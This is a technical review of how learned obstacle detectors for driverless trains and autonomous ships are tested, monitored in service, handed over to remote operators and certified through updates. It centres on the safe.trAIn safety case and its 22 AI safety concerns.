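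Research on longer ranges often uses OSDaR23, a public German set of railway recordings from cameras, lidar and radar. Its 45 short sequences contain 1,534 annotated frames, each combining the sensor data from one moment. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (Dominguez Sanchez, Diaz Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on this data to detect objects up to 250 metres away with a single camera. A train travelling at about 80 km/h could stop within that distance.

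The network's first stage finds objects and estimates their distance. Its estimates were off by 10 metres on average for objects within 50 metres and by 75 metres for those 200 to 250 metres away. On a curve, an error that large could place a person on the wrong track. The stage that locates distant objects found none of the road vehicles in its validation images. Those vehicles were all more than 200 metres away.

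Good results on OSDaR23 may not carry over to other recordings. *Release of the Open-Data-Set* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) compared a general-purpose detector with versions trained further on railway images, using test pictures from Deutsche Bahn that included crowded platforms and a station at night. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 1, calculated more strictly than AP@50.

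| Detector | Persons | Trains |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 0.345 | 0.000 |
| Trained further on OSDaR23 | 0.281 | 0.027 |
| Trained further on RailGoerl24 | 0.356 | Not tested |

Training on OSDaR23 made the detector worse at finding people, although the training and test images both came from German railways. It did let the detector find a few trains, whereas the general-purpose version found none. The test set had only 93 different people in four scenes, so the differences between the scores for people may be partly due to chance. Still, a developer cannot assume that more railway images always help.

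Some projects report much longer ranges. According to *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, a page from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, the SMART project's onboard sensors detected obstacles up to 1,000 metres away. Its successor, SMART2, added sensors beside the track and in the air. CORDIS reports that in a trial on 5 km of Serbian track, with a bicycle on a level crossing and a fallen tree, the combined system reached well over two kilometres. That would be far enough for any train in the earlier examples. A maximum range shows that the system can detect an obstacle at that distance, but an assessor also needs to know how often it does.

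### Boats, waves and wakes

Published scores for ship detectors can hide a similar weakness. A moving boat's wake is often larger and easier to detect than its hull, so a network may learn to detect wakes. *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) explains that such a detector misses slow or stationary boats and mistakes waves, reflections and old wakes for boats.

Suppose nine in ten boats in a test are moving, and the detector finds 97% of the moving boats but only 60% of the drifting ones. Its overall recall is 93%, which is higher than the marina detector's 89.68% and hides the poor result on drifting boats. *Hull First, Wake Second* therefore proposes reporting separate scores for boats with little or no wake and for the group with the worst result. It also counts false alarms on wake-like patterns and measures how far the detector's confidence drops when researchers weaken the wake in the picture.

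*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of maritime perception, lists fog, poor light, rain and strong reflections as causes of both misses and false alarms. *Approximate Supervised Object Distance Estimation on Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) cites two datasets that researchers can use to test detectors: MassMIND, a set of infrared images recorded in Massachusetts, and LaRS, a benchmark for obstacles on the water.

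An encounter-level test at sea would measure whether the ship detects each boat early enough to avoid it. If a ship travelling at 15 knots needs five minutes to assess the situation and turn, it has to detect a drifting kayak from 1.25 nautical miles away. With the wide-angle camera used for RailGoerl24, a kayaker rising one metre above the water would be less than half a pixel tall at that distance. A ship would need longer lenses, and probably several cameras to cover the horizon. Average precision is calculated over boats of all sizes in a set of pictures, so it does not measure whether a detector finds a boat five minutes before the ship would reach it.

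### Simulation, staged trials and shadow running

Developers can simulate encounters, stage them on a track or wait for them in normal service. In simulation they can vary one condition at a time. The data set by Neumaier and colleagues includes simulations of a van, a trolley, a rock and pallets on a digital copy of a Hamburg suburban line. All four obstacles stand still, because moving ones would have required more computing power and modelling.

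Another method is to insert virtual obstacles into real recordings. *OSDaR-AR* (2026) adds a person, a rock, a fallen tree, a cow, a horse and an Indian elephant to each of three OSDaR23 sequences. This produces 1,800 frames but only 18 encounters, all against the same three backgrounds. Even if the encounters were independent and a detector found every object, they would only support the claim that its miss rate is below 15%.

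Simulated encounters are useful for finding faults and for comparing two versions of a detector under identical conditions. They cannot by themselves establish a miss rate for the real railway, because nobody has shown that a detector makes the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones. Estimating that rate would also require the simulated obstacles to occur in realistic proportions.

Simulating the whole vehicle can also expose mistakes in how its parts fit together. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) describes tests of an automated shunting locomotive's software on a virtual test bench. The locomotive's digital map had only 27 points for a 1.5 km route, about one every 58 metres, so the calculated path deviated from the real track. This made the collision check fail and ended the run. Testing the detector on pictures alone would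 not have revealed the mapping problem.

Staged trials use real sensors, brakes and weather. In the Dutch trial, testers confirmed that the train slowed for a person near the track and stopped for a person half a metre from the track. A staged trial can show that a train responds correctly to a particular obstacle and, with enough repetitions, how reliably. But the testers choose the obstacles, so the measured miss rate applies only to the ones they chose.

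Shadow running avoids this choice. The detector operates on a train in normal service and records what it finds while a driver remains in control. Germany has fitted such a system to a Class 430 suburban train. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Vehicle Conversion AutomatedTrain* (2026), the conversion did not affect the train's existing authorisation, so the detector can run in the background on the national network. Railway Supply's *Swiss rail tests obstacle detection system for safety* reports that engineers in Switzerland mounted radar, a thermal camera and optical sensors on a locomotive to record data in fog, snow and rain.

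Testing on the railway itself is the best way to measure false alarms, because the train passes the shadows, signs and platforms it will meet in service. About 3,000 hours without a false alarm would show that they occur less than once in 1,000 hours. Misses take much longer to measure because obstacles are rare. If a train meets a person on the track once every 5,000 hours, 299 encounters take about 1.5 million hours. A hundred trains running seven and a half hours a day would need five and a half years, during which the developer could not change the detector. That is slow but possible, unlike the 110 years needed for the freight target.

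Analysts also have to determine the correct response to each encounter. Salako and Muhammad explain that this is easier when the software does not act, because analysts can see what happens next. If the software brakes and nothing happens, they have to work out whether a collision would have occurred without braking. In shadow running, they face this problem only when the driver brakes. But because the detector does not control the train, shadow running cannot show how the complete system behaves after a detection.

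Developers can also replay the recordings through a new version of the detector, which makes restarting the count less expensive. But any encounter they have used for training no longer counts as a test, and they will be tempted to train on the encounters the old version missed.

At sea, shadow running produces ordinary encounters much faster. A ship that meets another vessel every hour would record 299 encounters in under two weeks. But if only one vessel in 500 is a small boat without lights, recording 299 encounters with such boats would take 17 years, so developers would have to stage most of them.

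## Unfamiliar conditions, fallback and model updates in service

However much a developer tests, a ship or train in regular service will eventually meet something the tests did not include. The system then has to notice the problem and respond safely, perhaps with help from a remote operator. Afterwards the developer will probably want to retrain the detector, and someone has to decide whether the existing certificate covers the retrained version.

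### Limits that instruments can measure

Some limits of an operational design domain are numerical, and ordinary software can check them. It compares readings such as wind speed, wave height, visibility and the vehicle's own speed with stored limits. If a reading crosses its limit, the system has left its domain.

If the container ship's cameras need two nautical miles of visibility and the remote operator needs three minutes to take over, an alert at exactly two miles would come three minutes late. IMO therefore wants an alert when a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" its design domain, which might mean a warning at 2.5 miles. The software also needs a higher limit for returning to normal operation, or it will switch back and forth while visibility stays around two miles. Even with these limits, a visibility meter samples only the air at the ship, so it can show clear conditions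 until the ship enters the fog bank.

No instrument measures whether the boat ahead resembles the boats in the training images. For that, developers need out-of-distribution detection.

### A score for unfamiliar pictures

Most methods reduce each picture to a list of numbers and measure how far that list lies from those of known pictures. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested one such method on pictures from ships:

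1. A vision-language model, which takes an image and produces text, describes the scene in one sentence, concentrating on objects and hazards that matter for navigation.
2. A second model converts the sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The software compares this vector with the stored vectors of 1,000 ordinary pictures. Its measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
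4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest similarity found.

The researchers scored each of the 1,000 ordinary pictures against the other 999 and set the threshold at 0.2375, the value that 95% of the scores did not exceed. For example, a picture of a ferry with a similarity of 0.85 to its closest stored match would score 0.15, and the system would do nothing. If the closest match to a picture of a burning dock had a similarity of only 0.70, the score would be 0.30 and the system would raise an alert.

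The method flagged all ten test pictures edited to include hazards such as a burning dock, sheets of ice or floating containers. Ten successes out of ten support only the claim that it catches at least 74% of such scenes. It also flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary pictures, and these false alarms are a bigger practical problem. The system handles a picture every one to two seconds, so a 4% rate would mean 72 to 144 false alerts an hour if it reported each one separately. A higher threshold would reduce that number but let more hazards through. The method also relied on a vision-language model in the cloud, so a ship using it this way would lose the check if its internet connection failed.

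Christensen and colleagues knew of no earlier work on unusual camera scenes aboard autonomous ships. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes a model for a different task, predicting a vessel's future state and whether that state will be abnormal, so that the shipmaster can act beforehand. The model did better than two alternatives in most scenarios, but its performance varied with the vessel and the amount of noise in the data. A check tuned on one ship may therefore need retuning on another.

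On the railway, *SynRailObs* (2025) reports that learned obstacle detection performs significantly worse when conditions differ from those in the training data. *A Universal Railway Obstacle Detection System based on Semi-supervised Segmentation* (Guo, 2024) assumes that no training set can include every kind of obstacle. Guo's network therefore sorts pixels into two classes instead of looking for a list of named objects, and its training also uses the apparent motion between successive images. This makes detection less dependent on having seen a particular kind of object before, although the network still has to learn from examples what an obstacle looks like.

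The safe.trAIn project needed a reliable out-of-distribution check for its regional train but could not demonstrate one, according to Zeller and Schnitzer.

### Why a wrong answer can pass the check

An out-of-distribution check tests whether a picture is unusual, not whether the detector's answer is wrong. Fresh snow can make a scene unfamiliar while a person on the track remains easy to detect. But a kayak that covers 10 by 20 pixels takes up only about a ten-thousandth of a high-definition picture, and the rest is ordinary sea, so the score stays low whether or not the detector finds the kayak. In the method above, the vision-language model might also omit the kayak from its sentence, and the comparison would then not reveal anything unusual.

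The detector's own confidence is no more reliable, because the network is trained to tell known classes apart and can assign a high score to an object that belongs to none of them. It also produces no score for an object it misses.

*RailVQA* (2026) gives an example in which a bicycle lies across the rails and the detector reports "No objects" in all 20 frames. A vision-language model correctly describes the danger from the same frames, but it had been instructed to ignore the detector and told that bicycles are among the things the detector often misses. If an empty detector report is enough to trigger such instructions, they would also be active for most of an ordinary journey, because the track is nearly always clear.

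An assessor judging a check needs to know what share of the detector's misses the check flags. The test on the ten edited ship pictures does not provide this figure, because it covered only whether the scenes counted as unusual. A developer could measure the share by running the check on encounters in which the detector failed.

### Where to stop

Once the system detects that something is wrong, a train can usually brake and wait. But a long tunnel is a bad place to stop if there is a fire on board, and passengers cannot easily leave a train on a high bridge. In such places, it may be better to continue slowly to a suitable stopping place. If the train's cameras have failed but its lidar can still detect a person 70 metres ahead, it can stop within that distance from just over 40 km/h, at the deceleration of 1 m/s² used earlier. At 40 km/h, it would take seven and a half minutes to get through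 a five-kilometre tunnel.

The table gives some possible fallback responses. An applicant would have to work out the details for each route.

| Problem | Driverless train | Autonomous cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras unreliable, other sensors working | Slow down until it can stop within the range of the other sensors | Slow down and continue on radar while an operator watches |
| No reliable obstacle detection | Stop, then wait for staff or a remote driver | Hold position or anchor, and warn nearby ships |
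| The same, in a bad place to stop | Creep out of the tunnel or off the bridge if another check of the track is available | Leave the shipping lane slowly, with a person keeping the lookout |
| Connection to the operator lost | Continue to the next station if the train's own systems are sound | Go to a waiting area or anchor without help from shore |
| Propulsion lost | Stop and hold with the brakes | Anchor if the water is shallow enough, and call a tug |

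Two of these responses require the vehicle to move when its ability to detect obstacles is in doubt, so they are safe only if something other than the failed sensor monitors the way ahead. IMO says that more than one independent fallback state should be available where the risk assessment calls for it, and that a ship should be able to drop its anchor automatically or by remote control. The machinery should also support the fallback states when the connection to shore fails.

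Holding position is often a poor choice even when the ship can do it. Christensen and colleagues asked people to judge possible actions in 40 harbour scenes with fires, diving flags, people in the water or warning signs. Staying put was acceptable in 45% of the scenes. A vision-language model that chose between staying put and up to 15 short paths picked an acceptable action in 68%, but took 16 seconds to choose. With only 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so the model's advantage may be smaller than 23 percentage points.

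In ten scenes with a fire, the researchers also calculated how the boat's distance from the fire would change over one minute at one knot. On average, keeping course brought the boat 4.3 metres closer, while the model's choices took it 3.5 metres further away. In the worst case, the model's choice brought it slightly closer.

The boat in this project is five metres long and can hold its position using four thrusters that push in any direction. A cargo ship with one propeller and a rudder cannot hold its position in this way. If it loses power and drifts at 1.5 knots towards a shipping lane 0.75 nautical miles away, it will reach the lane in half an hour, possibly before a tug can arrive.

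### How quickly a person can take over

The MASS Code relies on a remote operator who is always ready to take over. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, in which takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. In 20 seconds, a ship at 15 knots travels 154 metres, slightly more than the container ship's length. That is usually tolerable at sea if the alert comes early.

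*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 navigators and video gamers in a simulator. The participants watched either one vessel or three, for 5 or 30 minutes, before a critical event that left them 20 or 60 seconds to act. Only some had a decision support system. The automation detected the problem and handed over control in the first event, but participants had to detect the problem themselves in the second.

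The participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Navigators did no better than gamers overall. Longer monitoring made participants bored but affected their performance only slightly. This is encouraging, although the longer period was half an hour, much shorter than a normal watch. The participants had also just dealt with one emergency when the second began, so they were probably more alert than an operator would be after weeks without an incident.

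The experiment shows which conditions make takeover harder, but it is too small to provide a failure rate for a safety argument. It had 32 participants, and its five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations.

Some ships might instead keep a small crew who rest until the system calls them. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about a similar situation, being called to the bridge of a conventional ship. In emergencies, the masters needed 2.9 minutes on average to get there and understand what was happening. Nine said five minutes, and the longest answer was ten. In the most stressful cases they remembered, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 available.

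These averages leave a margin of five minutes, but a master who needs ten minutes in an eight-minute emergency arrives too late. The masters also answered from memory, and their times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console does not make. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

Of the 37 masters in the survey who described their most stressful call, 27 found the handover by the officer on watch effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective, and 11 called them ineffective. A ship without a crew has no officer to explain the situation. In five trial runs by Christensen and colleagues, operators ashore found it hard to divide their attention between a map and the camera view. They wanted short messages, the hazard marked in the picture, and a permanent sign of who was in control.

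### One operator and several ships

Remote operation saves little money if every ship needs its own operator. Suppose one person supervises three ships, each of which needs ten minutes of attention once every ten hours. If these needs arise independently, then about one time in 30 when a ship needs help, the operator will be busy with another. But ships in the same fog bank, or with the same faulty update, may all need help at once.

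Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. An owner seeking approval for this would need to test simultaneous emergencies as well as single ones. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that operators prove their competence in simulator exercises that include degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers, rather than just complete a course.

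The connection may also fail when the operator is most needed. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated emergency that combined a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and the loss of contact with shore.

### Remote train driving

All the takeover times above come from ships, and they would be far too long for a train moving fast. At 100 km/h a train covers 556 metres in 20 seconds and then needs another 390 metres to stop. A remote driver who receives an alert about an obstacle within camera range therefore cannot prevent the collision, so the train has to brake by itself.

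Remote driving is more useful after the train has stopped. The driver can use the camera images to decide whether the obstacle was a plastic bag or a person, then bring the train to the next station at low speed. At 20 km/h, a half-second video delay adds less than three metres to the stopping distance. But if the train stopped because its cameras were dirty, the remote driver sees the same obscured images. An operator would then have to send someone to the train or use a separate camera.

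### How much credit the operator deserves

A safety argument might include the claim that the operator prevents nine in ten accidents that the automation would otherwise cause. The illustrative percentages in this table show why that claim depends on the kind of problem.

| Problem on the ship | System raises an alert in time | Operator succeeds after an alert | Problems left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
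| Fog beyond the cameras' limit | 99% | 90% | 11% |
| Detector misses an unfamiliar type of boat | 30% | 90% | 73% |
| Detector misses a familiar type of boat in clear weather | 0% | Not applicable | 100% |

Better operator training would hardly change the second row, because even a perfect operator could not solve the 70% of those problems that trigger no alert.

Claiming that operator takeover reduces risk tenfold seems defensible for problems that an instrument can detect several minutes ahead, if the applicant has tested it. Showing with 95% confidence that operators succeed in at least 90% of takeovers requires 29 successes in a row, under realistic workload and with the actual displays. When the perception system misses something without raising an alarm, the applicant should claim no risk reduction from the operator unless that person continuously watches the radar or another independent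 source. The same applies to obstacles in front of a fast train.

### A certificate for years and a model for months

A detector that meets something unfamiliar in service will need new training images. The developer may have a new model within weeks, but the certificate will still describe the old one. DNV said in 2023 that its conventional certificates are normally valid for three to five years, but that each new data point could invalidate a certificate for an AI system. That is literally true only if the system keeps learning in service. A frozen model changes only when it is updated, so assurance has to keep pace with the updates, which is the minimum DNV asks for.

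Rail companies update safety-critical software only once every several months or years because reassessment takes so long, according to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023). Zeller and colleagues expect learned models to change much more often, because operators may discover anomalies, the surroundings may change, or new laws may require additional tests.

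Their answer, developed for safe.trAIn, is a cycle that connects development, safety assessment and operation:

1. Engineers define the operational design domain and the design of the train, and safety analysts identify the hazards.
2. Developers prepare the data, train the network and test it separately.
3. They combine the network with the conventional software and test both in simulation, then on the train's actual computers with physical sensors.
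4. The new version runs on a train in shadow mode, where it only collects data. If the results are good, it controls the train in further tests.
5. An independent assessor examines the updated safety case.
6. The train enters service, and monitoring software looks for unfamiliar situations and gradual changes in the data. The recordings feed into the next version.

Each pass through the cycle produces new evidence for the new model. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, software can automatically rerun many of the tests and attach the results to the safety case. Experts still have to interpret some of the measurements, and people have to carry out the reviews. If the automated part takes two days and the independent assessment takes three months, the railway can release about four versions a year, and faster computers would barely change that. Zeller and colleagues say that how an assessor could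 reuse earlier results for a changed system is an open problem.

Automation also makes it easy to try many versions on the same test data. Suppose a model that falls just short of the required reliability has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The assessor should therefore know how many versions failed before one passed, or keep a set of encounters that the developer cannot use.

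### When an update needs a new assessment

The existing ship and rail rules do not require a full assessment of every version.

| Rule or process | What triggers a new check | Who makes the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | A major modification, or a change to the concept of operations | The owner, subject to the Administration |
| EU Regulation 402/2013 | A safety-related change that is significant | The company proposing the change |
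| safe.trAIn cycle | Any new model version | Nobody, because the check is automatic |

The rail regulation's criteria suit retraining better than the Code's definition of a major modification. Under the regulation, the company considers how serious a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and whether it can monitor the change in service and reverse it. If the change is significant, the company must carry out the full risk assessment and have an independent body examine it. Otherwise, it only has to document why the change is not significant.

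Retraining an obstacle detector is easy to reverse, since the railway can reload the old version. But the other criteria suggest that the change is significant, because missing an obstacle can kill someone, neural networks are new to train control, and obstacles are so rare that a fleet could run for years before anyone noticed that detection had got worse. It would be reasonable to treat every retraining as significant until railways have more experience.

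The regulation also requires the company to consider recent changes together, including those it judged insignificant. This is valuable for learned models because the tenth version may differ only slightly from the ninth but greatly from the first, which may be the only one an independent body examined.

### Better on average, worse for people crouching

Suppose a storm brings down many trees, and a railway's detector misses several of them. The developer adds pictures of fallen trees to the training data, retrains the network and tests both versions on the same 4,000 encounters.

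| Obstacle | Encounters | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People standing or walking | 2,000 | 14 (0.7%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| People crouching or lying | 200 | 2 (1.0%) | 8 (4.0%) |
| Large animals | 800 | 12 (1.5%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| Fallen trees | 1,000 | 32 (3.2%) | 9 (0.9%) |
| Total | 4,000 | 60 (1.5%) | 28 (0.7%) |

The old version failed the 1% target for regional trains, and the new one meets it with 95% confidence. But the new version misses four times as many people who are crouching or lying on the track as the old one did, perhaps because it has learned to treat low, dark shapes without branches as background.

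The increase from two misses to eight could be due to chance, so the developer compares the individual encounters. The new version finds one of the two people whom the old version missed, but misses seven whom the old version found. If both versions were equally good at finding crouching people, a result at least this bad for the new version would occur in about 3.5% of tests. With four kinds of obstacle, the chance of such a result for at least one of them is about 13%. The result therefore does not prove that the new version is worse, but it should not be ignored, and the sensible next step is to stage more encounters with crouching people.

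The rerun tests in the safe.trAIn cycle would reveal the problem only if someone had labelled these encounters separately and set a limit for them.

Keeping the old version would leave the train poor at detecting trees. The railway could instead run both versions and brake if either reports an obstacle. Together they would miss only one of the 200 crouching or lying people, but they might cause up to twice as many false alarms. An assessor would also have to examine the combination as a new design.

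## A safety case for a driverless regional train

An assessor judging a learned detector receives test reports, design documents, data descriptions and monitoring plans. A safety case connects these into a single argument, so the assessor can see which evidence supports which claim. The safe.trAIn project developed such an argument for obstacle detection on open track, and its partners have published their results, including what they could not show.

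### Claims, strategies and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN), which uses a different shape for each kind of element in the argument. The main claim is at the top, with narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. The examples in this table are for a train that has to detect people on the track.

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
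| Goal (rectangle) | A claim that is either true or false | The train detects people on the track in time in at least 99% of encounters |
| Context (rounded rectangle) | The limits within which the claim applies | A regional line, up to 80 km/h, by day and at dusk |
| Strategy (parallelogram) | The reasoning that links a goal to narrower goals | Argue separately for daylight and dusk |
| Solution (circle) | A reference to evidence | A report on 299 staged encounters at dusk without a miss |
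| Assumption (oval marked A) | Something the argument relies on without proof | The people in the staged encounters resemble those on the real line |

A diamond below a goal means the engineers have not yet developed the argument for it. This makes missing evidence easy to spot, but readers cannot judge the quality of the existing evidence from the diagram. For example, the diagram would look the same even if everyone in the staged encounters wore a reflective vest.

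AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, provides GSN patterns for learned components. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Developers work through six stages and fill in the pattern for each with their own claims and evidence.

1. Scoping: they determine what the component has to contribute to the safety of the system, such as detecting a person 150 metres ahead.
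2. Requirements: they translate this into something they can test on a network, perhaps finding an adult 14 pixels tall in four out of five successive pictures.
3. Data: they argue that the pictures are suitable and include, for example, enough adults in dark coats at dusk.
4. Training: they justify their choice of network and how they trained it.
5. Verification: they test the network on pictures that played no part in its development.
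6. Deployment: they show that it still works on the train and that the rest of the system can cope with its errors.

This produces a chain of claims from the hazard to the individual test. But AMLAS is not based on any particular weaknesses of AI, so developers have to know which ones to look for. The safe.trAIn team used AMLAS for its data and training work and added a list of known weaknesses.

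### Sixteen partners and two hazards

The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with funding from the German economics ministry. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the final report of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, lists 16 partners. Siemens AG led the project, and the others included the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, several software companies, two universities, the Fraunhofer research organisation and the standards bodies DIN and VDE. Three companies from the TÜV group, which inspect and certify technical equipment, also took part.

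The partners wanted a prototype and a convincing method, not a train ready for approval. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, states that the project did not aim for a complete safety case. Gaps in the evidence therefore do not mean that the project failed, but they show how much work remains for a company that wants approval.

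The system had to detect people on the track and large objects that could injure passengers in a collision, such as trees, rocks and cars. The team began with detecting people because it could use data and knowledge from the car industry, and turned to large objects in the second half of the project.

One network marks the track in the camera image, while others detect people and large objects. Fusion software combines their results with lidar measurements. It sometimes requires matching detections from several sensors and sometimes accepts a detection from one, to balance misses against false alarms.

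The system then assigns each object to one of three zones. It observes objects in the outer zone and prepares for a possible emergency if one enters the warning zone, which is closer to the train's path. An object in the danger zone triggers an immediate response. Because the zones depend on where the system detects the track, an error in track detection can be as dangerous as failing to detect a person. If the network marks the neighbouring track by mistake, the system may detect someone standing in front of the train but not treat this as a hazard.

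### The five pillars of the argument

The project's target was to miss no more than 1% of obstacles. Siemens Mobility and Siemens AG based the argument for meeting it on five pillars.

| Pillar | What it should establish | What the project developed |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Development dealt with everything that matters for safety | A list of 22 AI safety concerns and a way to gather evidence on each |
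| Unconventional redundancy | Different sensors and methods catch one another's misses | A design with camera and lidar, and with both AI and conventional detectors |
| Understanding of causes | The networks give the right answers for the right reasons | Maps of influential pixels and tests for visual concepts |
| Testing | The system works on real and simulated data | A virtual test field, and recordings of dummies on a railway site in Berlin |
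| Monitoring in operation | The system notices unfamiliar conditions | Run-time monitors and a method for detecting unfamiliar objects |

Zeller expects the pillars to compensate for one another's weaknesses. For example, closer monitoring in service could make up for an incomplete understanding of why a network gives its answers. This is sensible, but the partners have published no rule for how much strength in one pillar makes up for weakness in another. Several pillars can also fail together. If nobody thought of people in wheelchairs when describing the operational design domain, they may be missing from the training images, the test scenarios and the list of visual concepts.

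According to Röhrig, the project considered using dissimilar detection paths for redundancy but did not implement the idea in concrete form. This is consistent with Meller and colleagues' list of detectors in the test system, all of which use AI. Röhrig also found it unclear whether the components performed better together than individually.

For the third pillar, the team computed saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a network's answer, and compared them with the labelled track. Suppose a map highlights 1,000 pixels, the track covers 1,500, and 500 belong to both. Together they cover 2,000 pixels, so the overlap score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The highlighted pixels outside the track may mean that the network is relying on masts or bushes beside the line, or that it has found a legitimate clue in the gravel. Someone has to interpret the map, which Röhrig criticises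 as subjective.

The team also tested whether a network had learned the visual concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail", and both received identical scores. Zeller attributes this to the network responding to context common to both. It might, for instance, have been responding to the rails around the obstacle more than to the obstacle itself. A test on ordinary pictures could easily miss this, because people and vehicles on the track always appear with rails around them.

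The method for detecting unfamiliar objects compares parts of an image with stored features of known objects. It correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, both outside the design domain in that test. It also flagged people whose important features were hidden. A train should brake for a person in an unusual pose, but braking for every signal box would make it impractical, so the list of known objects has to be very thorough.

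### One concern from claim to evidence

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project works through its list. The team chooses the concerns relevant to the system and splits each into sub-goals. It then gives every sub-goal a verifiable requirement, meaning one that is clearly either met or not, and gathers the evidence.

One example is a lack of robustness in the track detector. The claim that "the detector is robust" is too vague to test, so the safety case splits it into three sub-goals.

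| Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness against deliberate attacks is not relevant here | Experts in safety, AI and railways approve the reasons | A written argument |
| The detector copes with the adverse conditions in its design domain | PI(*Dᵢ*) ≥ *vᵢ* for every condition *i* | Tests on altered pictures |
| A search has found no unknown weaknesses | PI(*D*cf) ≥ *v*cf | Tests on the difficult pictures that the search produced |

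Here PI is a performance indicator, *D* is a set of images and *v* is the threshold for that set. For the track detector, PI is the average overlap between the track the network marks and the real track, where 1 is a perfect score. The conditions are sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image.

Suppose the threshold for droplets is 0.90. Testers add artificial droplets to 1,000 real pictures, and the network scores 0.93, so it meets the requirement. If it had scored 0.85, the developers would have improved it, perhaps by training it on more pictures with droplets, and tested it again.

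The threshold is the weak point. Schnitzer and colleagues want it to reflect how likely and how severe each condition is, but they give no numbers. A high average can also include complete failures. The score of 0.93 could come from 950 pictures with an overlap of 0.98 and 50 in which the network lost the track altogether, so the network would fail in 5% of the pictures and still pass. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that it may be impossible to determine how such a measure affects the safety of the whole train, and they leave the threshold to expert judgement.

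The team ruled out deliberate attacks because it judged in its risk analysis that the likelihood of someone crafting images to fool the train's perception system was close to zero. That seems reasonable for now, since a vandal can stop a train by much simpler means. But the estimate rests on an assumption about people's behaviour, and the railway would have to revisit it if such attacks became easy.

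The project's published examples also concentrate on finding the track. Besides this worked example, the team generated automatic validation reports for the track detector and one stage of the sensor fusion. It also analysed how the camera, two stages of the fusion and the track detector could fail. None of these examples covers the person detector, even though failing to detect a person is the most obvious hazard.

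### What became of the 22 concerns

Zeller and Schnitzer go through the whole list and report how far the project got with each concern.

| Outcome | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Measurements or tests can show mitigation (9) | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness; discriminative bias in the data; inaccurate labels; insufficiently representative data; inappropriate splitting of the data; AI-related hardware issues; operational data issues |
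| Reviews and documents can show mitigation (8) | Inadequate specification of the design domain; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; inappropriate transparency to stakeholders; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor model design; integration issues |
| The project could not show mitigation (4) | Gap between synthetic and real data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
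| Not relevant, in the project's view (1) | Concept drift |

Suitable methods therefore exist for 17 of the 22 concerns, but this does not show that the detector passed 17 tests. Zeller and Schnitzer do not publish the thresholds or scores. Some of the measurements also require judgement. For example, one data quality tool produces three-dimensional histograms that experts have to interpret.

Inaccurate labels are one concern that developers can measure. One person might label only the metal rails as track while another includes everything between them, and the network would learn a mixture of the two. Schnitzer and colleagues propose written guidelines, a knowledge test for labellers, and manual checks of a sample. They also propose training the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately corrupted ones, to find out how much such errors matter.

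Documents are the natural evidence for some of the other concerns. Independent experts can review a team's reasons for choosing its network, even though nobody can measure whether those reasons were good. A review is less satisfying for the design domain, because it can establish that the team followed a careful procedure, but the team may still have forgotten something.

The gap between synthetic and real data was one of the four concerns that remained open. The proposed requirements are that a network score about equally well on both kinds of picture and that its internal activity be similar for both. Equal scores prove little by themselves, because a detector could miss 5% of people in each set but miss different kinds of people. Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had satisfactorily shown this problem to be absent.

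This also affects concerns in the first row of the table. The robustness test adds artificial droplets, darkness or noise to real pictures, and is convincing only if a network responds to these artificial effects as it would to real ones. An assessor who accepts the robustness evidence is therefore relying on a claim that the project could not support.

Developers would first need a way to find corner cases, the rare and difficult situations within the design domain. They would then have to show that the network handles them and that their out-of-distribution check is reliable.

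Uncertainty includes noise in the image, gaps in what the network has learned, and doubt about whether the image belongs to the intended domain. Zeller's presentation describes uncertainty handling as partially implemented in the sensor fusion. Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address the topic, presumably because passing on confidence values is much easier than showing they are correct.

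Data drift is a gradual change in what the cameras capture, such as new types of vehicle at level crossings. Methods exist for detecting it, but the team had not applied them to the train.

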